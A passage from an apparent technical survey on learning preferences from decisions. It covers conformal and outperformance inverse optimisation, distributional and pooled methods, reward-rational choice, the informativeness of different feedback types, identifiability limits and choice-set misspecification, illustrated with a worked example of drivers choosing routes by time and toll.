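| A for both | 6 | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| B for both | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| C for both | 3 | 0 | 21 | 10.5 |
| Each driver's own choice | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Route B is the best for the firm and looks nearly right to both drivers, although neither took it. An app that relied on a single estimate of λ would do worse. If the estimate were 0.625, it would have to toss a coin between B and C, for an average actual gap of 1.5 and a perceived gap of 6. If the estimate were 2.5, it would toss a coin between A and B, and both gaps would be 3.

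### How badly a single estimate can do

Lin and colleagues construct an example in which the standard estimate does arbitrarily badly. People have to meet a requirement using two goods, and one unit of the second good meets as much of it as u units of the first. The two goods actually cost the same per unit, so the right decision is to take one unit of the second. People's perceptions of the costs are spread evenly over all directions, from "only the first good costs anything" to "only the second does". If u is 100, over 99% of people still choose correctly. The other 0.6% think the first good is so cheap that they take 100 units of it.

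One such person in the data is enough to spoil the estimate. Both decisions are optimal at exactly one ratio of weights. That ratio brings the suboptimality loss to zero, so the observer will choose it however rare the odd decision is. Every mixture of the two decisions is also optimal at that ratio, and Lin and colleagues assume the observer recommends one of the tied options at random. The actual gap then averages √2(u − 1)/4, which is 35 when u is 100, although the objective value of the right decision is only 0.7. Both gaps grow without limit as u increases.

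Some of the error comes from breaking the tie at random. An observer who instead picked the tied option that most people had chosen would be right in this example. But the estimated weights no longer show which option that was, so the observer would have to check the log.

Making the estimate itself more robust doesn't help here, because the method of Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, which guards against the worst distribution near the recorded one, can return the same weights. Lin and colleagues explain that a low suboptimality loss means only that the recommended and observed decisions are about equally good under the estimated weights. It doesn't show how they compare under the true or perceived weights.

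Their solution is to make the recommendation robust instead. The observer keeps a set of plausible weights, called an uncertainty set, and recommends the decision whose worst cost over that set is lowest:

minimise over x the maximum of f(θ, x) over all θ in the set.

The set contains all weight vectors of length 1 within an angle α of the point estimate. If u is 100 and α is 5 degrees, one unit of the second good can cost at most 1.0 and 100 units of the first can cost up to 9.7. Any angle between 0 and 90 degrees leads to the right decision in this example.

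### Calibrating the set

In most problems the angle matters. If it is too small, the set leaves out many people's views, and if it is too large, the recommendation guards against weights that nobody holds. The method that Lin and colleagues call conformal inverse optimisation chooses it from the data:

1. Split the log into training and validation decisions, and estimate the weights from the training part by any method.
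2. For each validation decision, find the weights that make it optimal and are closest in angle to the estimate. Record the angle.
3. Choose a coverage level γ, such as 90%. With N validation decisions, put the angles in increasing order and set α to the one in position γ(N + 1), rounded up.

With probability at least γ, the resulting set contains weights that make the next person's decision optimal. The argument comes from conformal prediction, a general technique for attaching reliable error ranges to predictions. If all the decisions are independent draws from the same population, the next person's angle is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the order. The guarantee doesn't require knowing how perceptions vary, but γ can't be higher than N/(N + 1).

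Suppose the delivery firm has estimated λ at 2.5 from earlier trips and uses Clara's and Anna's trips for validation. Anna's choice is optimal at 2.5, so her angle is zero. Clara's choice is optimal only if λ is 0.625 or less, and 0.625 is 36 degrees from the estimate. An α of 36 degrees covers both choices, but with only two validation decisions it guarantees a coverage of just two-thirds. The set includes every λ from 0.625 upwards. With weights of length 1, the worst-case costs are 25.4 for A, 19.1 for B and 19.2 for C, so the firm recommends B.

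That answer is right, but only narrowly. If the firm had started from an estimate of 0.625, the same procedure would have given worst costs of 30, 20.4 and 19.2 and recommended C. The angles also depend on the units, so recording tolls in cents would produce a different set.

The coverage guarantee averages over all the validation sets the observer might have drawn. Lin and colleagues also bound how far the coverage obtained with one set can be from γ. This bound is very loose. With 200 validation decisions, it allows an error of more than 50 percentage points, and reducing that to 10 points takes about 10,000 decisions. In their simulations, coverage was already close to the target with 100 or 200 decisions, and with 50 it was above the target.

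Coverage concerns decisions, so the set need not contain the true weights. To bound the two gaps, Lin and colleagues need two more quantities. The first, η, is the greatest distance between any two weights that explain the same decision. The second, σ, is the greatest allowed distance between people's average perception and the truth. If the set covers every decision, then

perceived gap ≤ (2 sin α + η) μ + η μ_rec

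actual gap ≤ (2 sin α + η + σ) μ* + (η + σ) μ_rec,

where μ, μ* and μ_rec are the average sizes of people's own decisions, the truly best decisions and the recommended ones. The paper's preprint has 2 − 2 cos 2α in place of 2 sin α. That is the square of the largest distance between two weights in the set, and it is smaller than the distance itself when α is below 30 degrees, so the printed bounds are then too optimistic.

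### Results with simulated people

Lin and colleagues tested the method on two problems, with 1,000 simulated decision makers for each. In one, people looked for the shortest path between random points on a grid with 120 road segments. In the other, the knapsack problem, they chose the most valuable selection from 10 items within a weight limit. Each simulated person perceived every cost or value at between half and twice its true size, plus random noise.

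Each comparison method used a single estimate, found either by minimising the suboptimality loss or by a gradient method that Berthet and colleagues published in 2020. These methods had access to the same data as the new method, including the decisions it set aside for validation. The table shows average reductions over 10 repetitions, and the ranges reflect different choices of γ.

| | Reduction in actual gap | Reduction in perceived gap |
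|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 20.1–30.4% | 15.0–23.2% |
| Knapsack | 40.3–57.0% | 13.5–20.1% |

Results improved quickly as γ rose to 50%, then stayed level or got slightly worse. The bounds on the gaps require full coverage, so they don't explain why a set that covers only half the decisions worked so well. Lin and colleagues suggest tuning γ on further data, or setting it fairly high if no further data is available.

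The method needs a fair amount of data because it splits the data between estimation and calibration. With 160 shortest-path decisions, it had no advantage over a single estimate. As the log grew, the single estimate soon stopped improving, and the method began to outperform it. The method took about half a second per recommendation, compared with a hundredth of a second for the single estimate.

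No real people made any of the decisions in the 2024 paper's experiments. Mila, a research institute in Montreal, lists another paper by the three researchers, *Conformal Inverse Optimization for Adherence-Aware Prescriptive Analytics*, about advice that people are more likely to follow.

### Improving on what people did

Lin and colleagues still look for weights that explain people's decisions. In *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, Akira Kitaoka instead looks for weights under which the best decision is at least as good as the observed one on every criterion.

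Suppose a driver takes route B but forgets her discount card and pays 8 euros at the gate instead of 4. Her trip costs 20 + 8λ, and no λ makes it optimal. The suboptimality loss is lowest at λ = 0.625, because a driver who hardly minds tolls loses little by overpaying. An observer using this loss would therefore wrongly infer that she cares little about money, when she had only forgotten her card.

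Kitaoka's loss uses a different benchmark:

(value of the best option) − (value of the best option that is at least as good as the observed one on every criterion).

For this driver, the benchmark is route B at the normal toll. The loss is zero whenever B is optimal, so λ can be anywhere from 0.625 to 2.5, the same range as if she had remembered her card.

The new loss makes no difference for Clara and Anna. Of any two of the three routes, one is faster and the other is cheaper, so no route is at least as good as another on both criteria. Each driver's benchmark is therefore her own choice, and the observer gets the same unsatisfactory compromise as before.

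It also can't help with a sensible choice that no weighted sum explains. Suppose a fourth road takes 26 minutes and costs 2 euros. No other road beats it on both criteria, and a driver might choose it because she dislikes extremes. But it is better than A only if λ is below 2, and better than B only if λ is above 3, so no value of λ ranks it first.

Kitaoka compared the new loss with the suboptimality loss on five problems, using three optimisation algorithms for each. The new loss did better in 14 of the 15 combinations of problem and algorithm. The gains were largest in a knapsack problem where he had made optimal decisions worse by removing one unit of each item with a probability of 20%. With the simplest algorithm and 20 kinds of item, the new loss led to weights that matched or beat every observed decision in 98% of runs, compared with 16% for the suboptimality loss. With 100 kinds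 of item, the figures were 76% and 0%. The one exception was also in the knapsack problem, where the suboptimality loss did better in 148 runs and the new loss in 75, with an algorithm that probably had too little time to converge.

Three of the problems used real records, such as which papers researchers had cited. But all the tests scored the methods by how far their solutions fell short of the observed decisions, the shortfall the new loss is designed to prevent. The tests don't show whether anyone would prefer the new solutions.

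The method also has a statistical guarantee. With 10 weights, 1,000 decisions and at most three candidate solutions per occasion, we can be 95% confident that weights that outperform every logged decision will fail on at most 26% of new ones. Fatemi and colleagues' bound, which assumes that people always choose optimally, is 2.6% for the same numbers of weights and decisions. Kitaoka's bound is weaker partly because it allows for suboptimal decisions and partly because it covers any weights that fit the log, not only those chosen by a particular rule.

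Weights can outperform people's decisions without reflecting what those people want. If people must divide a fixed number of hours among several activities, equal weights make all divisions tie for best. Kitaoka's loss is then zero whatever the people did, so the observer learns nothing about their tastes.

### A distribution instead of a number

Another option is to accept that Clara and Anna have different preferences and estimate how preferences vary. In *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning*, Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger (2026) do this for choices that an integer program can describe, such as routes. They assume that each person makes the best choice given their own preferences, which are drawn from a distribution that depends on the circumstances. The observer needs to know only the circumstances and the share of people who used each road, not individual trips.

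To train the model, they draw many sets of costs from the predicted distribution, solve the route problem for each, and compare the resulting road shares with the observed ones. They then adjust the model to make draws more likely if they lead to roads whose predicted share was too low. This method matches averages, as maximum-entropy IRL does, but it places the randomness in a person's costs rather than in their choice.

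The driver's 20 trips (15 on B, 4 on C and 1 on A) show how hard it is to tell mistakes from disagreement. With β fixed at 0.5, the maximum-entropy method fitted them as the trips of one driver with a λ of 0.97 who sometimes makes mistakes. But they could equally have come from 20 drivers who never make mistakes and have different values of λ. If the logarithm of λ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.56, then 20% of drivers have a λ below 0.625 and take C, 5% have one above 2.5 and take A, and the rest take B. The median λ is 1, close to the 0.97 estimated for a single driver.

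The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the city closes route B, the driver who makes mistakes will take C on 84% of mornings, but only about two-thirds of the drivers with varied tastes will take it. Observing the same people several times would also help tell the explanations apart, as it does with split votes in pairwise comparisons.

Hudson and colleagues tested their method in a simulated ridesharing service that assigns drivers to riders. Drivers may not follow the route the platform expects, so the platform used the learned distribution to limit the average cost of the worst 5% of outcomes. The researchers measured "post-decision surprise", the squared difference between the cost the platform expected and the true average cost. Their method reduced this surprise by a factor of 1.6 to 25 compared with other methods that learn distributions, and by a factor of 2.4 to 114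 compared with a platform that knew drivers' average preferences exactly but ignored how much they varied.

These factors overstate the practical benefit, since surprise counts early arrivals as well as late ones, and the competing methods rarely led to late arrivals. Hudson and colleagues did not compare their method with conformal inverse optimisation. They call it the closest existing approach but note that its uncertainty set doesn't change with the circumstances. They also generated all the drivers' costs from a known family of distributions, and real drivers' costs may not fit any family an analyst would try.

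### One person, observed many times

One person's decisions can also be inconsistent with each other. Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026), in *Pooled Inverse Optimization*, consider someone who faces the same problem every day, such as a patient who keeps a food diary for months. They assume that each record is the same optimal decision plus noise.

Earlier methods found a separate optimal decision for each record, so the problem grew with the number of records. Ahmadi and colleagues find a single optimal decision that is closest to all the records together. If they measure closeness by squared distance, only the average of the records matters. With 50 variables and 10,000 records, their method typically took 8 milliseconds, while the standard formulation reached its time limit with 100 records.

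If the noise averages to zero, the expected error in the estimated decision after K records is at most 2σ/√K, where σ is now the typical size of the noise in one record. The mean of the records is typically within σ/√K of the true decision. The estimate is the possible optimal decision closest to that mean, so it can't be further from the mean than the true decision is. Adding the two distances gives the bound. If a patient's daily records are typically off by 300 grams, 100 days of records reduce the expected error to at most 60 grams.

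The assumption that errors average out would fail for a patient who never reports her snacks, because her reports would always understate what she eats. It also fails for route choices. A driver whose usual route is B can depart from it only by taking another route, so the average of her trips always differs from B in the same direction.

If a driver always takes road B when choosing among the same three roads, observing more trips reveals nothing new about the driver's weights. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that the same holds for repeated decisions in any linear problem with a unique best decision, where a cone of cost vectors explains the decision. They therefore report the decision and the full cone instead of one estimate of the weights.

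### Error or taste

The methods differ most in what they treat as a mistake.

| Method | What counts as error | What counts as taste |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal (Lin and colleagues) | Any difference between a person's perception and the true weights | Nothing, but the perceived gap measures how bad the advice looks to each person |
| Outperformance (Kitaoka) | Choosing an option that another beats without being worse on any criterion | The trade-off between criteria, which everyone is assumed to share |
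| Distributional (Hudson and colleagues) | Nothing | Every difference between choices made in the same circumstances |
| Pooled (Ahmadi and colleagues) | Every difference between a person's repeated decisions | The one decision behind them |

We can't tell from the data which of these is right for Clara and Anna. Clara may overestimate what her time is worth to the firm, or she may want to get home to a sick child. Someone has to decide which it is before choosing a method, and that decision affects the advice more than the choice of loss or algorithm does.

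### Do decision data remove the need for experts?

Lin and colleagues present it as an advantage that the people they learn from are "not necessarily experts". No single person needs to be an expert. Clara and Anna are both wrong about the value of an hour, but the firm can still find the best route from their choices.

Clara's and Anna's mistakes point in opposite directions, so averaging their perceptions cancels much of the error. With weights of length 1, Clara's perception is 0.32 from the truth and Anna's is 0.46, but their average is only 0.10 away. This last distance is limited by σ, which appears in the bound on the actual gap and does not shrink with more data.

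Suppose all the firm's drivers think as Clara does, perhaps because a manager once told them that an hour was worth 120 euros. They all take route C. The firm estimates a λ that explains every trip, the uncertainty set shrinks to almost nothing, its coverage is perfect, and every driver is happy with the advice. Yet each trip costs the firm 3 minutes more than it should, and the firm cannot detect this from its log.

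The simulations could not reveal this problem, because the simulated crowd was right on average about how the values compared. Each person multiplied each true value by a random factor between 0.5 and 2, which averages 1.25. On average, people therefore overestimated everything by about the same proportion, and this does not change which path is shortest or which items are worth packing. Real drivers, however, may all use the same outdated map, or all notice a toll more than the same amount spent on fuel.

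Lin and colleagues consider a limit on σ reasonable, since drivers care about travel time and their perceived costs should not be too far from it. But a platform can check this only if it knows the true travel times, in which case it can find the fastest routes without the drivers. The drivers' decisions would still show which routes they find acceptable, and perhaps what the map leaves out, such as a junction that is hard to cross. For anything the platform can't measure, it has to trust that the crowd is right on average. IRL requires similar trust in one demonstrator, so the method still depends on the expert's role but shares it among many people.

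All this assumes that one λ is correct for everyone. If Clara and Anna are commuters who pay their own tolls, a λ of 0.5 can be right for one and a λ of 3 for the other. Then no single actual gap applies to both, and recommending B to both would leave each of them slightly worse off than her own choice. An app that knows which driver made which trip can suggest C to Clara and A to Anna.

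## How much does each kind of data reveal?

An app that gives Clara and Anna separate advice has to learn each driver's λ from her own data, which may be limited. How fast it learns depends on how much a single trip or answer reveals. Trips, answers and logged decisions look too different to compare directly, so we need to put them in a common form.

### One formula for many kinds of data

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat almost any human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, in which people pick better options more often. Some options are not things a reward function can score. The reward function of a self-driving taxi gives a number to a trip, but not to a sentence or the press of a button. A grounding function ψ therefore translates each option into the trip it would lead to. The probability that someone chooses option c from the choice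 set C is

P(c) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. If an option could lead to several trips, the formula uses their average reward.

In a comparison or a demonstration, the options are already trips, so ψ leaves them unchanged. The mapping is less obvious when the options are instructions. Suppose the driver is now a passenger in the taxi and can say either "use the toll road" or "avoid tolls". The first instruction fits both routes B and C. If the taxi would pick one of them at random, the average cost is 17.5 + 8λ, compared with 30 for route A. A passenger who never makes mistakes would therefore ask for the toll road only if her λ is at most 1.56.

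As β grows without limit, only the best options keep a noticeable probability, and each choice turns into inequalities:

r(ψ(c)) ≥ r(ψ(c′)) for every c′ in C.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, these are linear in the weights.

| What the observer sees | Choice set | What it shows if she makes no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison: she taps B rather than A | A and B | B costs no more than A |
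| Demonstration: she drives B | Every route she could have driven | B costs no more than A or C |
| Improvement: the taxi plans A and she changes it to B | The taxi's plan and hers | B costs no more than A |
| Instruction: "use the toll road" | Everything she could have said | B and C cost no more than A on average |
| Switching off: she stops the taxi at the interchange on its way along C | Stopping it or doing nothing | Waiting at the interchange costs no more than finishing route C |

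The last row shows how much depends on ψ. Jeon and colleagues treat switching a robot off as equivalent to having it stand still for the remaining time, but a passenger who stops the taxi probably wants to get out or take the wheel.

Jeon and colleagues do not list the logged decisions of inverse optimisation in their tables, but the formula applies to them directly. The choice set is the set X of decisions open to the person, ψ maps each decision to itself, and the inequalities are those that define the inverse-feasible set. A logged decision to take B therefore reveals the same thing as a demonstration of route B, if the observer assumes the same alternatives for both.

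The paper also derives the Boltzmann rule from maximum entropy, as Ziebart and colleagues did, but the distribution has to match only one average, the amount by which the person's choices fall short of the best. A larger average shortfall means a smaller β. At λ = 1, a driver who wastes an average of 0.76 minutes per trip has a β of 0.5, and one who wastes 1.9 minutes has a β of 0.2.

### Counting the inequalities

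A choice among n options gives n − 1 inequalities and a comparison gives only one, but the extra inequalities can add little information. On the road with 30 forks, a single trip gives over a billion inequalities. Nearly all of them are redundant because λ is a single number, so at most two can matter: the one that sets its lower limit and the one that sets its upper limit.

Information theory gives a fairer measure. An observation with n possible outcomes can reveal at most log₂ n bits, which is 1 bit for a comparison, 1.6 for a choice among three routes and 30 for the trip with 30 forks. So the trip can reveal no more than 30 yes-or-no questions that each split the remaining possibilities evenly.

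Someone who asks questions can choose them to split the possible values of λ evenly, but a log only records choices between existing roads. If nobody makes mistakes, the three routes separate drivers only at λ = 0.625 and λ = 2.5, however many trips the log holds. An app can ask about hypothetical roads, such as whether a driver would rather spend 30 minutes on a free road or 20 minutes on a road with a toll of t euros. She pays if λt is at most 10, so the answer separates drivers at λ = 10/t. The table shows the search for a driver with λ = 1, where the app sets each toll to split the remaining range in half.

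| Evidence | Toll offered (euros) | Answer | Range left for λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trip on B | | | 0.625–2.5 |
| First question | 6.40 | Pay | 0.625–1.563 |
| Second question | 9.14 | Pay | 0.625–1.094 |
| Third question | 11.64 | Don't pay | 0.859–1.094 |

Ten questions would leave a range about 0.002 wide. The search would take longer with real people, because the best questions are close to ties and people make more mistakes on those. At β = 0.5, this driver answers the first question wrongly 14% of the time and the third 31%. The app would have to repeat its questions, although how often she makes mistakes is also evidence about λ if the Boltzmann rule holds.

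Jeon and colleagues point out another trade-off. A person acting freely chooses from many more options than an app could show on a screen, but the observer has to guess what those options were. If the driver has never heard of route C, her trip on B supports only one inequality instead of two, and the lower limit of 0.625 disappears.

### A few queries or unlimited queries

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures the ambiguity each kind of data leaves as the share of all weight vectors of length at most 1 that fits the data. With two features, these vectors fill a disc, and a single inequality removes half of it. The table applies this measure to a driver with λ = 1 who makes no mistakes.

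| Data | Range left for λ | Share of the disc left |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison, B over A | At most 2.5 | 50% |
| Any number of trips on B | 0.625–2.5 | 10.1% |
| All three comparisons among the routes | 0.625–1.25 | 5.4% |

One trip reveals more about the driver's preferences than one comparison, but the app can keep asking her for more comparisons. Her trips don't show how she ranks A and C, because she takes neither. When the app asks her to choose between them, she picks C, so her λ is at most 1.25.

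Larian and colleagues found a similar pattern in a gridworld, a small simulated map where a robot moves across white and grey squares. They compared demonstrations, comparisons, corrections (improved versions of the robot's route) and emergency stops. With five queries of each kind, demonstrations left the least ambiguity and emergency stops the most. Demonstrations stayed ahead at every budget they tried, from 1 query to 20, though comparisons came close from about 15. They describe comparisons as overtaking demonstrations as the budget grows, but none of their measurements show this. Comparisons come first only in the idealised case of unlimited data.

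These budgets are measured in queries, which leaves out the effort each query takes. A demonstration requires someone who knows the best route to perform all of it, while a comparison takes one tap. If a judge can answer ten questions in the time it takes to give one demonstration, the order could easily change.

Three propositions cover the unlimited case. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that nobody makes mistakes. The weights that fit every possible comparison are then a strictly smaller set than the weights that fit every possible example of any other kind:

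- Demonstrations rank the best trips above other trips from the same starting point, but they don't rank the other trips among themselves.
- Corrections can rank any two trips, but only if both start in the same place.
- Emergency stops compare the first part of a trip, followed by standing still, with the whole of the same trip. They reveal nothing about features that the trip doesn't contain.

The word "strictly" depends on a further assumption, which Larian and colleagues give in an appendix, that at least one comparison adds information the other data don't already imply. This assumption can fail in simple cases. If there are only two routes, a trip reveals as much as a comparison. If every trip starts from the driver's home, unlimited corrections reveal as much as unlimited comparisons.

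The result for demonstrations also holds only if judges can report ties, which the main text's definition of comparisons leaves out. Suppose the driver's λ is 2.5, so she sometimes takes A and sometimes B. Those trips reveal her λ exactly, because A and B are both optimal only at 2.5. If she can't report the tie, comparisons show only that she ranks both routes above C, which means λ is at least 1.25.

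Larian and colleagues also prove that one environment may not be enough, however much data it supplies. Suppose that none of the three routes has a tunnel. The driver's trips and her comparisons of these routes will be the same whether she loves tunnels or hates them, but her feelings would matter on the way to the airport, where the fastest road has a tunnel. More generally, if a second environment offers differences in features that the first does not, some change to the weights has no effect on any comparison in the first environment but, if large enough, reverses a comparison in the second. The theorem covers only comparisons between trips that are possible in the environment, so an app can avoid this limit by asking about an imaginary road with a tunnel.

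Their algorithm for choosing queries first picks the environments that together make the most inequalities available, then picks the most useful queries within them. They tested it on 50 gridworlds and 50 mazes with lava, holding out a fifth of each. With each kind of data, the algorithm's queries led to optimal behaviour in the unseen gridworlds, while the same number of random queries did substantially worse. Averaged over both domains, the algorithm used 4.9 environments with demonstrations, 6.9 with comparisons or corrections, and 8.9 with emergency stops. In the mazes, random comparisons did worse than random emergency stops, because two random routes rarely differ in how much lava they touch.

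The algorithm chooses queries for a teacher who already knows the true reward. The results therefore show how efficiently someone could convey known preferences, which is easier than discovering unknown ones.

### Six kinds of simulated feedback

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) studied much larger datasets in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They simulated six kinds of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and comparisons of descriptions. A description scores a cluster of similar situations and actions instead of one recorded stretch of behaviour.

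Of the ten environments, six involved simulated bodies learning to move, one was a robot-arm task and three were driving tasks. For each environment, the researchers generated five datasets, each with either 10,000 stretches of up to 50 steps or 10,000 descriptions. They trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback, then trained agents to maximise each model's score.

The two kinds of feedback based on descriptions generally produced the best agents, but demonstrations did best for a simulated swimmer. Ordinary comparisons, the standard choice in RLHF, had no clear advantage. Descriptions may not work as well when people provide them. Each simulated description included the average true reward of its cluster, so 10,000 of them amount to a coarse copy of the true reward function. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback would be hard to collect.

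They also added noise to the rewards behind the feedback. Reward models trained on ratings and comparisons then lost more accuracy than those trained on descriptions. The noise mostly reversed comparisons between stretches of similar quality, so it may understate the errors of people who misunderstand a question or press the wrong button.

A reward model that resembled the true reward did not always produce a good agent. With the four-legged "Ant", the learned rewards correlated highly with the true one, but the agents did badly. Agents controlling the simulated humanoid came close to expert performance even though the correlation was poor, possibly because rewards that look very different can favour the same behaviour.

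### What unlimited data cannot settle

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which rewards favour the same behaviour. They assume that the observer has enough data to know the person's full policy, including the probability of every action in every state. For this part of the paper, they also assume that the behavioural model is correct.

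If the person follows either a Boltzmann-rational policy or the maximum causal entropy model, the policy determines the reward except for two kinds of change:

- *Potential shaping* assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Whatever the person gains by entering a state, she gives back on leaving it.
- *Redistribution* changes the rewards for the different states that an action might lead to, but keeps the action's expected reward the same.

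Neither change affects which of two policies is better in that environment. With either model, unlimited data therefore reveals the person's full ranking of policies there. A person who never makes mistakes reveals less. Her behaviour shows which policies are optimal only if she takes every optimal action some of the time, and even then, except in trivial cases, it doesn't show how she ranks the others. If a driver likes A and B equally but always takes B, the observer can't learn that A is just as good.

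The remaining ambiguity becomes a problem when the environment changes. Suppose there is a traffic jam on route B one morning in ten, and the driver has to choose a route before she knows whether there is one. From her choices, the observer works out that B costs her 24 on average. This fits both a driver for whom the trip always costs 24 and one for whom it costs 20 on a clear road and 60 in a jam, since 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 24. The observer can't tell these two drivers apart, however many trips he sees under these traffic conditions. But if jams start to occur every other morning, B still costs the first driver 24 while it costs the second 40, so the second should take C, which costs 27.

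Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen however small the change in the environment. The old data would also fit a driver for whom a clear trip costs −976 and a jam costs 9,024. If the chance of a jam rises from 10% to 11%, this driver's average cost rises from 24 to 124. In general, the inferred reward can be as far from the true one as their measure allows.

They prove the same for a change in the discount factor, γ. Suppose a reward function adds 90 points for reaching the interchange and takes away 100 one step later. At γ = 0.9 the two cancel out, since 0.9 × 100 = 90. At γ = 0.95 the penalty counts for 95 points, so reaching the interchange looks 5 points worse. Scaling up both the bonus and the penalty would make this difference arbitrarily large.

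These are worst cases, and they arise because Skalse and Abate allow the reward to be any function of the state, the action and the next state, including functions that value a clear road at 976 minutes, which nobody does. An observer who assumes that the cost is minutes plus λ times the toll rules out such rewards in advance, so an estimate of λ carries over to other roads as long as the assumption is correct.

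More varied data can reduce the ambiguity without such assumptions, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed for several environments. If the observer sees the driver's choices both when jams are rare and when they are common, the two average costs give two equations:

0.9 × clear + 0.1 × jam = 24 and 0.5 × clear + 0.5 × jam = 40.

The only solution is 20 for a clear road and 60 for a jam.

Constraints can help in a similar way. While route B is open, a driver who makes no mistakes never reveals how she ranks A and C. If roadworks close B for a morning, she has to choose between them, and the log records a comparison she would otherwise have had to make in an app. Skalse and Abate report that in 2023 Metelli and colleagues extended the analysis of several environments to ones with constraints. Logs for inverse optimisation often already contain this variation, because budgets, capacities and prices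 change from one decision to the next.

### Decisions under uncertainty

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show that uncertainty can make a person's preferences easier to identify from her decisions, even though the observer has to work out what she believed as well as what she wanted. They study yes-or-no decisions that turn out to be right or wrong, a setting known as inverse decision theory. Their main example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack.

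Let c be the cost of treating a patient who isn't having a heart attack, and 1 − c the cost of failing to treat one who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected costs are

c(1 − q) for treating and (1 − c)q for not treating.

Treating has the lower expected loss whenever q is above c. The doctor's preference is thus a threshold, which the observer can find by looking for where her decisions change. Suppose she treats patients whose probabilities are 24%, 35% and 60%, and sends home those at 5%, 12% and 17%. Then her c lies between 0.17 and 0.24. If it is 0.2, she considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

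Now suppose the doctor has a perfect test for heart attacks. Every q is 0 or 1, so every doctor treats the same patients, whatever her c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no algorithm can learn c in this case, even from unlimited decisions.

With uncertainty, the observer can learn c to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, from

log(2/δ) / (pε)

decisions. Here p measures how common cases near the threshold are, and it is 1 if the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In that case, 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the number rises to 738. No method can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor.

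The same formula applies if the doctor ignores some information, for example by looking only at blood pressure and heart rate, as long as she uses the rest as well as possible and the observer knows what she ignores. If the observer doesn't know, the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and the proof requires an extra condition on how different decision rules relate to each other.

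Uncertainty matters for the doctor's decisions because every case has a right answer. When the answer is obvious, the doctor doesn't have to trade one kind of mistake for another. The driver's three routes involve a trade-off between time and money, so her choices reveal something about λ even if she knows exactly how long each route will take. In both examples, the most informative decisions are the ones the person finds difficult.

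The observer must also know the probability of a heart attack in each case, and the doctor must judge it correctly from whatever evidence she uses. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that the observer would rarely know these probabilities in practice, and that people may not minimise expected costs.

### Combining demonstrations and comparisons

Because reward-rational choice gives a probability for each kind of data, an observer can combine different kinds by multiplying their probabilities. Suppose a driver takes B once and, when asked about the other two routes, says that she prefers C to A. The observer considers three values of λ equally likely at first and assumes that β is 0.5 for both the trip and the answer. The table shows how likely each value is after the observer sees the data.

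| λ | Trip only | Answer only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.8% | 54.4% | 36.3% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 45.0% | 62.9% |
| 2 | 38.6% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

The answer distinguishes a λ of 1 from a λ of 2 much better than the trip does. The answer slightly favours a λ of 0.5, but the trip is evidence against it. If the driver takes more care on the road than with the app, the trip should have a higher β and count for more.

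Metz and colleagues report that Ibarz and colleagues (2018) and Bıyık and colleagues (2022) used demonstrations and comparisons in separate phases, whereas Mehta and Losey trained a single reward model on several kinds of feedback. The results of Larian and colleagues suggest starting with demonstrations, because a few of them rule out most of the possible weights. Questions can then target the remaining weights, as the app did after the trip on B.

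The practical benefit of the combination is less clear. Li, Zeng and colleagues reported large gains when they estimated one reward from both kinds of data. Larian and colleagues combined demonstrations with each of the other kinds, and their algorithm's queries led to nearly optimal behaviour in unseen environments. But its queries had already achieved this with a single kind of data, so adding a second could improve the results very little.

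Metz and colleagues trained six reward models separately and averaged their scores. For a simulated runner called HalfCheetah, the average did as well as the best single kind of feedback. For Walker2d, a two-legged walker, it did no better than the typical single kind. In a preliminary experiment with HalfCheetah, every pair of feedback kinds without corrections did better than either kind alone. Corrections were the weakest kind in that experiment, and combinations that included them did worse.

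Averaging may be part of the problem, because it gives a model full weight even on questions its data reveal little about. If the observer averaged the first two columns of the table instead of multiplying the probabilities, λ = 2 would still have a probability of 19.6%, even though the driver's answer had almost ruled it out.

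## What happens when people do not choose as the model says?

Suppose a driver with a λ of 0.3 knows about routes A and B but not C, and takes B. She values an hour of her time at 200 euros, so C would suit her best despite its price. Counting both time and money, C comes to 18.6 for her, compared with 21.2 for B and 30 for A. An observer who assumes she chose among all three routes concludes that λ is at least 0.625.

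More data make this worse. Suppose the observer is choosing between the true λ of 0.3 and a false λ of 1, and assumes a β of 0.5. If he thinks she knows all three routes, each trip on B multiplies the odds in favour of the false value by about 3.7. After ten trips, the odds are roughly 450,000 to 1. If he had left route C off the list, the same ten trips would have moved the odds slightly towards the true value.

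### Options the person never had

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), Freedman, Shah and Dragan sort an observer's errors about a person's options by whether the best option was open to the person and how the observer's list of options differs from the person's own. They tested each kind of error with simulated people in four small gridworlds, where the squares held varying amounts of lava and reaching one corner earned 2 points. The simulated person gave the best demonstration on her own list. A robot then inferred a reward from it twice, once with her list and once with a wrong one. The regret is the number of points the robot lost by using the wrong list, averaged over 24 pairs of lists.

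| Was the best option open to the person? | The observer's list | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of her options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options she didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options, including the best one | 0.228 |
| No | Does both | 2.059 |

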